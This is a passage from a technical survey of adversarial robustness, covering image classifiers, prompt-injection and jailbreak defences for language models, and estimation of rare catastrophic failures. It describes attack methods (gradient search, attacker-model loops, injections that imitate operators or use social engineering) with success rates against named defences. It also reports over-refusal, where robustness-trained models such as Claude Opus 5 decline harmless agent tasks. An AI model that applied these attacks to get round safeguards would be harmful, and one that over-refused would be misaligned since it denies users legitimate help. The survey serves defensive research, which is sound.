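The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but image recognition may not be one of them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, a 2020 paper, measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets and found them much larger than the changes that attackers usually make. If classes are that far apart, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, because it can change its answer in the empty space between them. But training may not find it. The paper also measured distances only between original images, and human judges in a study by Bartoldson and colleagues found that a permitted change can sometimes make a picture look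 like something else. Today's robust classifiers do lose clean accuracy, but nobody has shown that this loss is unavoidable for images.

### More training data

Part of the loss may come from a shortage of examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with two classes, each a cloud of normally distributed points in d dimensions. The noise is set so that one labelled example is enough to classify clean points with 99% accuracy. Learning a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε in every coordinate requires a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d, whatever the learning method. Quadrupling the number of pixels would therefore roughly double the data needed for robustness.

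Their experiments on real images were consistent with this. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images. Much of the resistance to attacks it gained in training did not extend to new images.

Whether robustness requires extra training examples depends on the data. In a second task, every input value is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer one needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, because rounding removes small changes. MNIST's handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step to an ordinary network was nearly as effective as the best defences of the time against changes of up to 0.1. Robustness on MNIST is therefore poor evidence of robustness on colour photographs.

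Developers can also meet much of the data requirement with unlabelled examples. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does, and only the accuracy part needs labels. Extra unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in some simple models, more data can widen the difference in clean error between robust and ordinary training. In practice, additional images have raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

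### Robustness that disappears under better attacks

High robust accuracy may only mean that the attack was weak. One of the most common reasons for a weak attack is *gradient masking*, where the defence's gradients are missing, random or misleading even though adversarial examples still exist close to the input. PGD, which follows gradients, then fails to find these examples, and the model looks robust.

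*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven depended on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's paper had set for the attacker. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last.

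Some defences pass the image through a filter that strips out suspicious changes but has no usable gradient. Since the filter's output looks much like its input, the attacker can run the filter normally in the forward pass and compute the gradient in the backward pass as if the filter did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough for an attack that takes many steps. If a defence alters each image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations.

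Developers can also check for signs of masking. A single-step attack may succeed more often than PGD, or a random search may find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. It is a particularly clear warning if an attack fails even with no limit on the change, because the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, but this helped less than one would hope. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. The defences' creators agreed that the attacks worked in every case but one, where nobody replied. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The new attacks were usually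 simpler than the original ones, and some used only the model's outputs where gradients were unusable.

Adversarial training survived far better. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network below 47%, roughly the figure originally claimed for it. One reason is that adversarial training needs PGD to find damaging changes for the network to learn from, so it succeeds by making those changes less damaging rather than by hiding them. Mądry and colleagues had also already run the checks for masking.

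This protection depends on the attack used in training, as the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM-trained networks shows. Athalye and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training that needed less computation and relied partly on one-step attacks, and it kept only 15% accuracy against changes half as large. Tramèr and colleagues found that many papers had combined adversarial training with a new defence and achieved less robustness than adversarial training alone. The new defence had weakened the training attack, so the network was trained on easy examples.

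AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench leaderboard, is a partial remedy. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes its four parts: two versions of PGD that need no tuning, a search for the smallest successful change to the input, and an attack that uses no gradients. Some fail badly on certain classifiers, but in the paper's tests at least one always worked well. Tramèr and colleagues argue, however, that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. A fixed test is therefore best treated as a minimum standard.

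Some recent defences still mask gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examines one whose loss was so jagged that gradient attacks had little chance of succeeding. Two existing tests would have revealed this. Automated attackers may eventually make such checks routine. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a language-model agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. These results are from March 2025, and newer models may well do better.

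### Certified robustness

A better attack can lower a model's measured robust accuracy, so the measurement is an upper limit on the true value. *Certified robustness* provides a lower limit through a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated size alters the model's output. Adversarial training offers no such guarantee for deep networks.

The best-known method for large networks is *randomised smoothing*. Given a classifier f and an image x, the developer makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs f on each copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if this class has probability p_A, and p_A is more than one half, then no change with an L2 length below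 R can alter the smoothed answer, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and f answers "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies. Then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of "cat" answers can fall only gradually. A change of length 0.3 can lower the share no further than 75%. The share cannot reach 50%, where another class could tie, until the change has length 0.64. The argument does not depend on f's internal workings, so it applies to any classifier and any attack within the radius.

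A radius of 0.64 corresponds to a small change in an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255, the standard L∞ limit, produces a change of length 1.74. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by only about 3/255. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, it moves each value by less than 0.5/255.

Developers cannot compute p_A exactly, so they estimate it from samples and use a lower bound in the formula. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, such as 99.9%. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if f gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which limits R to 3.8σ. More noise raises this cap but makes the picture harder to recognise. At σ = 1, the typical noise is as large as the whole range from black to white.

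Work from 2025 and 2026 still builds on this relation between noise, agreement and radius, so certified radii remain comparable in size to σ. For σ from 0.25 to 1, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify ranges from about 1 to 4, and an image reaches it only if f gives the same answer on every sample. Recent research tries to make f's answers agree more often at a given noise level, or to reduce the computation required. f usually needs training on noisy images before its certificates are useful (*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, 2026). *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise, to clean each copy before classification.

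Certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 hours on a GPU, according to *RRISE* (2026). *RRISE* avoids most of this sampling by training a second network to predict how the classifier's answers would divide among the classes. It then calibrates the predictions so that the certified radii hold with high probability.

A 2025 position paper, *Position*, argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. The definition of a certificate implies at least two limits. First, a small L2 radius covers neither heavy artificial snow nor a rotated picture, and it has no obvious counterpart for a sequence of legal moves in Go. Second, the certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same within the radius, so if the smoothed classifier is wrong about the original image, it will be wrong in the same way about every image the certificate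 covers.

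## Adversarial training of language models and agents

Attackers target language models in two main ways. In a *jailbreak*, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to commit a crime. In *prompt injection*, as in the Cline case, the attack comes from someone other than the user. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Developers use adversarial training against both attacks, but they have to change almost every part of the procedure that works for images to apply it to text.

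### What changes with text

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can raise a pixel value by 2 and then recompute the gradient, but it can't change a token such as "invoice" by a small amount. The gradient can only indicate which substitutions might help, and the attacker then has to try them. The best-known attack of this kind is *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG takes 500 steps with 512 trials each to find a string of 20 tokens. That is 256,000 trials for one attack, whereas adversarial training on images often uses ten PGD steps. Gong, Wang and Liu (2026) estimate in *LocalAlign* that running such a search inside training would increase the computation required more than 10,000-fold.

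The set S of permitted changes is also hard to define for text. For images, researchers can define it with one number, ε. But a jailbreak can be any message a user can type, and an injection can be any text that fits on a web page. Limiting the number of altered words would achieve little, because attackers have no reason to respect the limit and one added "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. PGD's projection step therefore has no obvious equivalent for text.

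The right response to an instruction can depend on who wrote it. "Forward this to my accountant" is a normal request from the user but an attack if it appears inside an email the agent is reading. Research on prompt injection usually assumes that the surrounding software marks which parts of the model's input to trust. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *SecPO* and exclude cases where the agent must work out for itself whom to trust.

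Finally, it is harder to tell whether an attack worked on a language model than on an image classifier. With an image classifier, the attacker only needs to compare two labels. With a language model, a person or another model has to judge whether the answer is harmful, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, gave 250 adversarial prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that worked, was 40.8% under a simple rule that counted every answer as harmful unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals. The rule missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes. With a language model as the judge, the rate was 18.4%, or 0.4% if only fully usable harmful answers counted. The language model may also overcount, since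 a non-expert labeller found much lower rates of harm in a preliminary check.

These errors are more harmful in a training loop, because an attacker model trained on the judge's scores may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Attacks written by people or other models

The most direct replacement for PGD is an author who writes attacks, sees how the model responds and tries again. People are good at this but too slow to write a fresh attack for every training example, so developers use an attacker model. SecPO, a method for training models to resist prompt injection, works as follows:

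1. Take an ordinary task that comes with some data, such as a passage to summarise, and insert an instruction from an unrelated task into the data.
2. Have an attacker model propose eight versions of the inserted instruction.
3. Run the model in training on all eight.
4. Have a judge model score each answer from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the inserted instruction, and suggest improvements.
5. Keep the best version and repeat, for 30 rounds in all.
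6. Train the model on the best attack found, so that it prefers the answer it would have given without the injection.

Each example therefore requires 240 attempts, so one pass through the 19,157 examples takes about 4.6 million. Chen and colleagues made this practical by running the attacker and judge on commercial models that handle many requests at once. Training an 8-billion-parameter model still took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

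Developers can also train the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker model writes an attack and receives a reward that depends on the target's answer, and training makes rewarded attacks more likely. A trained attacker can find strategies that its designers never described. But the developer has to retrain the attacker when the target improves, and so has to train two models against each other. Chen and colleagues consider this almost infeasible outside the leading AI companies.

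### Perturbing embeddings

*Continuous adversarial training* avoids the search over words by changing *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a language model converts tokens into before processing them. These numbers can change by small amounts, so gradient steps work again. The developer takes a harmful request, shifts its embeddings in the direction that makes a harmful answer more likely, and trains the model to favor a refusal at the shifted embeddings.

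The shifted embeddings generally match no real tokens, so the model trains on inputs that no user could type. The method works only if the resistance carries over to real text, and it largely does. In tests reported in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), the method lowered the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks on the small model Zephyr-7B from 85.6% to 7.5%.

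Their own contribution, WARDEN, keeps the attack and changes how training combines the losses from a batch of examples. Instead of the plain average, its central term is

τ · log( average of exp(loss/τ) )

where τ controls how much attention goes to the hardest examples. Suppose one attacked example has a loss of 1 and another a loss of 3. With τ = 10 they get 45% and 55% of the weight in the update, which is close to an average. With τ = 1 they get 12% and 88%. WARDEN adjusts τ during training, so that rare attacks to which the model remains vulnerable are not lost among the many it already resists.

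The gains were largest where the original method had left the highest attack success rates. On Mistral-7B, one form of embedding training left an average attack success rate of 44.1%, and WARDEN reduced it to 20.6%. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the rate for one attack by 2.5 percentage points. Many of the smaller differences in the study are no larger than that.

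### Training a separate filter

A developer can also train a second model to inspect the main model's inputs or outputs, without changing the main model. Most such filters are trained on known attacks, but DataSentinel is trained on attacks optimised against the filter itself. The filter is a language model whose only task is to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If it omits the key, the text has probably diverted it, and the system rejects the text. Training is a min-max problem like that of Mądry and colleagues, in which the attacks are optimised to evade the filter and the filter is trained to be diverted by them, so that it omits the key.

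A filter is easy to add because it requires no change to the main model, but many injections are hard to catch because they look harmless out of context. A note saying that company policy requires an extra step before rescheduling a meeting could be an attack or a real policy. A filter strict enough to block such a note would also block legitimate text.

### The October 2025 re-evaluation

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, ran the largest independent check of these defences. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model, four are filters and two, including DataSentinel, rely on a secret test. The researchers attacked them using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

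Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two prompt-based defences let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's ready-made injections but more than 95% of those from the search attack. The search attack was less successful against the PIGuard filter (71%) and against MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions (76%, or 95% once the attacker knew how it worked). Against DataSentinel, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning made the model perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

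The three defences that train the model failed almost completely:

| Defence | What the training does | Strongest attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful content | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Teaches the model to take instructions only from a marked part of the input | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
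| Meta-SecAlign | Teaches the model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions | Automated search | 96% |

Meta-SecAlign had let through only 2% of the benchmark's fixed attacks. Many of the attacks that succeeded against StruQ and Meta-SecAlign imitated messages from the system's operator, and neither defence had taught the model to reliably distrust such messages when they arrived as data.

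People did even better than the automated methods. On a subset of tasks that both attempted, the search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could attack each defence, but it still shows that passing an automated test is weak evidence of safety against many determined attackers.

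Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. They argue that adversarial training has been shown to give meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks inside the training loop, and that it then protects only against the types of attack it searches over. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, where networks trained on one-step attacks often failed against PGD. DataSentinel's failure suggests that optimising inside the loop isn't enough if the search is weak or too narrow.

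The study provides less evidence about how hard the defences were to break, because the researchers deliberately gave themselves a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail at all. They acknowledge that filters remain useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Training against stronger attacks

SecPO followed this advice, and Chen and colleagues tested it with the same search attack that had broken Meta-SecAlign. They identified two faults in Meta-SecAlign. It trained on weak, ready-made injections, and its loss function, which comes from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), had a flaw.

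For each example, let g be the answer to the user's task and b the answer to the injected instruction. DPO computes a margin

m = β · [ log( π(g | x) / π₀(g | x) ) − log( π(b | x) / π₀(b | x) ) ]

and minimises −log σ(m), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here x is the input with the injection, π gives the probabilities of the model in training, π₀ gives those of the original model, and β is a constant. The margin grows as the model comes to favour g over b more strongly than the original did, and the loss then fades.

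The original model is a poor starting point on an injected input because it strongly favours b, so a model that improves on it a lot may still not be very good. SecPO keeps the formula but computes π₀ on the clean input, without the injection. An ideal model would behave on the injected input exactly as the original does on the clean one, and developers have both the original model and the clean input during training.

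If an injection shifts the original model's log-odds by 50 towards b and β is 0.1, SecPO's margin is always 5 lower than DPO's. When DPO's margin reaches 5, the model has only just returned to the preference it had before the injection, but the factor that scales DPO's gradient has already fallen to 0.7% of its maximum, while SecPO's is still at 50%. The two factors are about the same on examples where the injection had little effect, so SecPO concentrates training on those where the original model was most easily misled.

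Chen and colleagues measured the two changes separately on 1,024 test tasks. The first two attacks in the table use automated search and count as successful if any of 800 attempts works. The third, PISmith, trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against each defended model and then allows ten attempts.

| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | With stronger attacks | With stronger attacks and SecPO loss |
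|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tree search | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tree search | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

For the larger model, the worst result across the three attacks fell from 94.0% to 13.3%. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability barely changed. The training used none of these attacks, so the protection carried over to new ones, although all three use a language model to write persuasive text.

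The Qwen results also cast some doubt on the claim that attacks must be generated during training. To save money, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on attacks they had already found against Llama, rather than optimising new ones against Qwen as it trained. With the new loss, this fixed set of strong attacks was enough to reduce the attack success rate to 13.3%. With the old loss, genetic search still succeeded on 60.9% of tasks, compared with 29.2% for Llama, which was trained on fresh attacks throughout. This suggests that fresh attacks may help, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show by how much.

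Protection also extended to agents, even though the training examples contained no tool use. On 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle work such as email and travel bookings, attacks with 800 attempts per task succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The text-trained model also resisted every injection written into an image in a test that allowed 1,600 attempts.

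Chen and colleagues read the attacks that still worked on agents and found that they often used social engineering, presenting an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on a second agent benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed the attack. The defence raised the average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack from about $6 to $35, which would deter an attacker sending injections to thousands of strangers far more than one pursuing a single valuable target.

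These tests have two important gaps. They used automated attackers, although people were the most successful attackers in the 2025 study. They also ran the larger model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, though many agents rely on it.

### Cheaper training and weaker tests

Other recent methods avoid the repeated search. LocalAlign makes each training example harder by using a wrong answer that is closer to the right one. Suppose the user asks whether a forecast is sunny, and the right answer is "true". Older training data might contain an injected multiplication problem whose answer, 98, is easy to tell apart from "true". LocalAlign has a language model write an injection whose answer is close but wrong, such as a question about rain whose answer is "false". This takes one model call per example. Training then gives more weight to examples where the wrong answer is nearly as likely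 as the right one.

Gong and colleagues tested mainly with five ready-made types of injection and reported the result for the most successful one. When they adapted the injections to imitate the markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, the success rate on questions about long documents was 56% with Meta-SecAlign and 9% with LocalAlign. The difference was smaller on questions that require combining several documents, where the rate was 55% with Meta-SecAlign and 23% with LocalAlign. They suggest that an injection is harder to isolate when the model must draw on many passages.

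LocalAlign also reduced the models' ordinary ability somewhat. Its scores were at most 2 points below those of Meta-SecAlign, which had itself lost some ability. Compared with the original models, LocalAlign lowered Llama's score on an instruction-following test by more than 6 points and a small Qwen model's score on a general-knowledge test by more than 7.

*Activation consistency training* works inside the model. Irpan and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as a defence against jailbreaks, and Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, adapted it to prompt injection and to models that reason step by step. They pair each clean prompt with an attacked version and compare the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer, on the last few tokens before it begins to answer, which are the same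 in both prompts. Training minimises

Σ ‖h(attacked prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and those last tokens, where h gives the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original. For prompt injection, the clean prompt is the same task without the injection. For jailbreaks, it is the plainly worded harmful request, which the original model would refuse. The aim is for the disguise to make no difference by the time the model starts to respond.

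Activation training suits models that write out long chains of reasoning, because it need not supervise the reasoning. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a trained attacker with eight attempts per example succeeded 37.0% of the time against activation training and 57.4% against a rival method, which teaches the model to reproduce its clean reasoning and answer. One set of ready-made injections succeeded 29.6% of the time against activation training and 4.4% against the rival, so a developer who ran only that test would have chosen the method that did worse against the trained attacker.

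Activation training did better against jailbreaks. Trained attackers succeeded almost every time on the undefended models, but almost never on three of the five models after this training. Shah and colleagues had prepared the training attacks in advance, so a fixed collection again gave some protection against an adaptive opponent. However, neither method reliably stopped injections on Google's small Gemma-4 model, and the researchers have not tested either method on agents.

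Each result in the next table comes from a test run by the researchers who proposed or adapted the method. The tests used different models, tasks and attackers, so the final column is not a ranking of the methods.

| Method and test | Attacker | Comparison method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecPO, Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search, 800 attempts | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Activation training, GPT-OSS-20B | Trained attacker, 8 attempts | 57.4% | 37.0% |
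| LocalAlign, Llama-3.1-8B on multi-document questions | Five ready-made types, adapted | 55% | 23% |
| WARDEN, Mistral-7B | Four standard jailbreak attacks, averaged | 44.1% | 20.6% |

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of working, eight attempts would succeed on 0.8% of tasks and 800 attempts on 55%. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, so their success rate may rise faster. SecPO's 13.3% is therefore stronger evidence of robustness than a similar figure from a few attempts.

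### Deployed systems and wrongly refused requests

AI companies also train their models on generated attacks, but outsiders cannot reproduce the work because, according to Chen and colleagues, production-scale adversarial training against prompt injection is proprietary and only partly released. They cite GPT-Red, a 2026 OpenAI system that automates the search for attacks through self-play. On AgentDojo, the SecPO-trained Qwen model resisted the 800-attempt search attack about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which combines several proprietary defences. Chen and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 is at least a hundred times larger.

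On a larger set of 1,838 agent tasks with fixed injections, Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 7.6% against their own model. They also cite the benchmark creators' figure of 8.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each model ran inside different agent software, which can itself block or enable an attack, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of training. Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, was one of the 12 defences in the 2025 study. When it was paired with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

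Making a model more resistant to attacks can also cause *over-refusal*, in which the model turns down requests that it should carry out. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on most attack benchmarks. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the success rate of the four jailbreak attacks to 0%, but the model's score on 40 simple, harmless requests fell to 65%. Another version lowered the attack success rate from 6.25% to 4.50% while keeping the model about as useful as before.

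Commercial models show signs of the same problem. Chen and colleagues ran several on AgentDyn, a set of 60 harmless tasks in which an agent must read outside data and change its plans accordingly. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic designed with resistance to injection in mind, completed 70.0%, and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The far smaller Qwen model completed 71.7% both with and without SecPO training. The researchers inspected the failures and attributed much of Opus 5's lower score to excessive refusals. AgentDyn is demanding because a model trained too heavily to distrust outside text will ignore useful information along with the attacks.

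Some companies also try to withhold help from attackers. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to write prompt injections for them, while several capable Chinese open models agreed. Attackers can use the open models instead, so the refusals help defenders only while the closed models are better at writing attacks.

### Three Anthropic models under automated attack

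*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is an outside test of jailbreak resistance in three recent commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco attacked the models with HackAgent, a tool built by his own laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The attacker could see only the models' replies. The test covered 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

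Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, had almost stopped working. They succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Attacks that rephrase the request worked more often. Two of these were tested on all three models. One is a tree search, which tries several rewordings and builds on the most promising. The other rewords the request once, using a persuasion technique.

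| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attacks that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success among replies, tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Success among replies, persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, had the highest success rate overall. Fable 5's advantage came partly from returning nothing to 44% of the attacks. When it did reply, tree search succeeded against it about as often as against Opus 4.8, but it resisted persuasion far better. Every request in the study was harmful, so the results do not show whether Fable 5 would also often return nothing to harmless ones.

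The size of the gap between the two Fable models is uncertain. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model, which may have been better at persuasion, and he did not rerun the earlier tests with it. The judges also disagreed widely, with one confirming 20% of the suspected successes and another 66.5%. Fable 5 was the most robust model however many judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5.1 as the least robust if one or two votes were enough. Fable 5.1 was more robust than Fable 5 to tree search on requests that endangered children, where the attack succeeded on 5.5% of requests, compared with 10.2% for Fable 5.

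## Training against rare catastrophic failures

The best injection defences in the previous section still fail on several per cent of tasks. That may be tolerable in an assistant that sorts email, but not in a system that could cause a disaster with one action. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) define *high-stakes reliability* as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure during deployment. A system that did nothing would meet this standard, so they also measure how well the system does its job.

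### Searching for catastrophes before deployment

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way to reach this standard. Developers train an adversary to search for inputs on which the model would do something catastrophic. The inputs are simulated, so the model's failures on them harm nobody. The developers train the model on each input the adversary finds, then repeat the search. When the adversary finds no more such inputs, they hope that none remain.

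The plan assumes that an overseer recognises a catastrophe when shown one. Ziegler and colleagues assume this too, but allow for an overseer who cannot practically review every output. People might examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions afterwards. The assumption becomes harder to meet as models improve, because a more capable model may write a long computer program that does harm no reviewer notices. Christiano thought the plan much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model, perhaps a person working with AI systems.

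The plan also assumes that the search covers the ways the model can fail, and Christiano saw this assumption as the plan's basic problem. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, and deployment tests the model a thousand times as much as the developers did, deployment will reveal about ten failures that they missed.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that developers could not know when their search was complete. He thought an adversary with enough extra information about the model might find every way it could fail. But a single missed failure can cause a catastrophe, and he saw no strong argument that could show developers had found them all. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the model is safe, because a poor search of an unsafe model can also find none. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence, but it requires an exact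 statement of what the model must never do, and Shah pointed out that nobody can write one.

### How much a clean test record proves

Developers could instead test the model on a large number of ordinary inputs. If it fails at rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is given by

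(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million, they need three million such tests, and a person or program has to check every output.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with this rate will fail about once a day if it receives a million queries a day. To have a 99% chance of handling a billion queries without a failure, a model must have a failure rate of no more than about one in 100 billion. Demonstrating that rate would take 300 billion tests without a failure.

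Evan Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, approaches the question from the other direction and asks how likely a model is to fail after a clean record. He starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on m clean trials. The chance of at least one failure in the next n trials is then

n / (m + n + 1)

A model that has passed a million tests has about an even chance of failing at least once in its next million inputs. The chance of a failure in deployment is small only if developers run far more tests than the model will receive inputs.

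Both calculations apply only to inputs from the distribution the developers tested. Three million tests without a failure on last year's queries give no bound on the failure rate for queries that an attacker writes after studying the model.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

A pass-or-fail test discards useful information because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

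Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that have not yet happened. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The researchers measure this for a few hundred or thousand queries and fit a curve to the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests a simple form for the curve. If p is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries, then

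−log p ≈ C · n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fit. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.03% and the worst of 1,000 has 0.25%. The values of −log p are about 8 and 6, so the tenfold increase in queries lowered it by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1.1%, and the worst of 100,000 about 3.4%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were below the true value. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but 900 clean tests alone would show only that the failure rate was probably below one in 300, not how the risk grows with use.

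Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by repeated sampling is expensive. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided the cost by computing the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which ignores every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* instead. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample k answers from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

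estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of producing answer xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the unsafe version's. The value of h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model rates the answer harmful and 0 if not.

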